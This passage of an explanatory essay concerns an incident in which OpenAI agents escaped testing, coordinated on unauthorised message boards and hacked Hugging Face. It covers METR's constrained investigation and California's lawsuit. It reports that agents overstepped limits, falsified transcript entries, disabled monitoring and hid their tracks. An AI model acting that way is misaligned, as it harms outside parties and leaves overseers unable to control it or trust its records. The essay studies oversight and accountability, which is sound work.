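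GPT-5.6 Sol did this analysis, and it also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had lied. They could have reduced this worry by having another developer's model read a sample of the same transcripts, if OpenAI had allowed it. They think their conclusions are less certain than they would be for a smaller incident that people could study by hand. They also think a similar investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

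The agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. All the alterations the researchers found were small, obvious tests, so they probably do not change the overall story. But they do weaken transcripts as evidence, because a court could no longer assume that a transcript shows what an agent did. Investigators therefore need a second record that the agents could not reach. Hugging Face's own logs can serve as one for part of the story. For example, its report that it cut the intruders off on 13 July matches the transcripts. Outsiders have no comparable check on what happened inside OpenAI.

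### The questions OpenAI did not let them ask

The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July.

The agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and other agents continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Both were outside the researchers' scope, as were the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, how it had investigated the incident and its plans to prevent another. The researchers did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and did not check its claims.

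The investigation established much of what happened and the reasons the agents gave. But an investigator could read everything the agents wrote and still not learn what OpenAI's staff knew about the earlier message boards, who was responsible for watching the agents, or why nobody stopped them. Somebody would have to find these things out to decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

OpenAI could also redact any information that was not already public, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used HPIM. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others. They were allowed to disclose the terms. They state at the top that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This assurance is useful, but readers have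 to take it on trust.

### Whether the company's consent is enough

METR defends these terms partly on practical grounds. Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies and does not want to discourage them from sharing information about serious incidents. They admit that they had this in mind while drafting and negotiating redactions, and that it affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their main conclusions. They also praise OpenAI for being forthcoming and call the exercise "an excellent precedent".

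Some evidence supports them. OpenAI twice gave them more data after they complained of gaps, and the published report is unflattering to the company. But they were under the same pressure to stay welcome as METR's reviewers at Anthropic, and readers cannot tell where that pressure affected the report.

In a *Guardian* article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, complained that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They proposed a federal agency modelled on the NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash. The agency could demand documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only when an incident met clear criteria,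 would look only at that incident, and would have to keep some information confidential.

The comparison with air crashes works well for evidence. Airlines must preserve wreckage and records, whereas OpenAI decided what would happen to HPIM. An AI agency with the NTSB's powers could find out what OpenAI's managers knew and make recommendations, but a court or another regulator would still have to decide what should follow. The agency would also have to compete with AI companies to hire people who can investigate thousands of agents.

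A coalition of policy and safety experts also asked the federal government for an independent investigation supported by outside auditors, according to MacKenzie in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. Fifteen states, including Pennsylvania, demanded more openness from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, says the company "released" an experimental model, but the main model in the attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Officials who have to work from news reports and company statements can easily get details like this wrong.

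### Looking for the root cause

METR had described a more thorough kind of investigation in July, before its researchers went to OpenAI. It proposed that AI companies log every incident in which agents clearly act against the intentions of their developers or users, and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. According to The Decoder, METR thought investigators should find out, among other things, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether particular training had encouraged it, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause.

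This table compares the access METR asked for with what its researchers had at OpenAI:

| What METR asked for | What the researchers had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not HPIM |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct what happened | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
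| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None |

The first three rows mostly concern what happened, and the researchers did fairly well on two of them. The last two concern why the models behaved this way, and the researchers got nothing on either. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training some agents to work together might have made them more likely to follow requests from strangers on the board, but nobody outside the company has been able to test this.

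METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a quicker one first to establish the basic facts. The experiments could also be expensive because they may require retraining a large model without part of its training data. A developer might reasonably object to doing this for every incident, but training a small model in a similar way might provide some of the same information at a much lower cost. The proposal is voluntary, and companies that expect embarrassing findings have the most reason to decline.

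### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. His suit does not need the company's consent. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which in California law means interfering with rights that a community shares. It makes four main allegations:

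- *Many more incidents.* OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had disclosed only 27 of these incidents to the public.
- *A foreseeable attack.* OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and without proper oversight, after ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped.
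- *Misleading promises.* The company assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while failing to follow its own policies.
- *A thwarted inquiry.* OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI disputes the suit's portrayal of it. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had worked extensively and transparently to understand the problem, published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

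The independent report only weakly supports this reply, because its terms excluded the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation. It does show that the company shared a good deal with researchers it had chosen to admit. The dispute over the thwarted inquiry may partly be about speed, since the state sued less than seven weeks after it served a subpoena on 30 September. The gap between 80 and 27 also needs explaining. Some of the other incidents may have been trivial, but outsiders cannot judge that without a list.

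The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. It also wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, about what the METR researchers' use of OpenAI's models was worth. If it instead counted a violation by each entity for every customer who had read a misleading promise, and there were a million of them, the penalties would total $5 billion. A court order about testing could matter more to OpenAI than a $400,000 penalty.

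No court had ruled on the allegations by early December 2026, and no further filing seems to have made the news. In his 22 November newsletter, Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Foreseeing an attack without understanding the model

Matthias argued that nobody is responsible for a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict, but California uses unpredictability as evidence against the developer. The California Attorney General says in the complaint that OpenAI was well aware that its models "do not behave predictably" and that they often take destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task. The state argues that OpenAI should therefore have expected trouble when it gave such models hacking tasks with some of their usual protections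 switched off.

This argument relies on what the models had done before, not on knowing which features in HPIM's network led it to join the attack. Some of the pattern was public. In May 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, a study in which OpenAI took part, described 44 incidents at major AI companies in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks. Inside OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. On 26 June, according to OpenAI, a model first gained administrator access to one of the systems later involved in the incident.

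OpenAI could reply that expecting agents to cheat on a test is different from expecting 700 of them to attack an outside company together. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote that the hack was "just a matter of time", but that was a week after OpenAI had announced it. Still, a developer does not normally have to foresee every detail of a harm to be at fault. An agent that had escaped from a test of hacking skill was fairly likely to hack something, even if nobody could have named the target or guessed how many agents would join.

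Pusateri's point about other labs could hurt this defence, because if every major lab had already identified the problem, OpenAI can hardly say that it was surprised. The point may still help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, much as Tesla argued that few cars had the features its own cars lacked.

It is harder to establish who at OpenAI knew what, and when. The complaint says that the company "ignored or missed" the warning signs, but ignoring a warning is a different fault from missing it. If an employee saw an alert in June and a manager decided to carry on testing, that looks reckless. If nobody looked at the alerts, the state will have to show that somebody should have, as with the triage company that never examined its results for patients on beta-blockers. Agents may have been exchanging messages in May without any person noticing until August. The evidence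 would be in alerts, emails and meeting notes. The METR agreement did not cover these, but a court can order OpenAI to produce them.

Some of the state's evidence concerns later events. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's discovery in the autumn that agents could disable its monitoring, and its study finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. This evidence may help persuade a judge that the danger continues, but it cannot show what OpenAI should have foreseen in July.

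They also show why voluntary disclosure may not last. OpenAI published both findings itself and told the state about the 80 incidents, and all of this is now evidence against it. Another company might conclude that it is safer to look less closely or say less. METR had the same worry about its own report. A law requiring every developer to report serious incidents would reduce the problem, because a company could no longer avoid trouble by keeping quiet. This would only work if someone could check whether the company had reported everything.

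If the state wins, a judge could order OpenAI to isolate its tests better, keep the usual protections on where possible, and have someone respond to alerts at any hour. None of this requires an explanation of why HPIM acted as it did. An order to train that behavior out of future models would be much harder to write or enforce, because the judge would need to know what caused it and how to tell whether it was gone.
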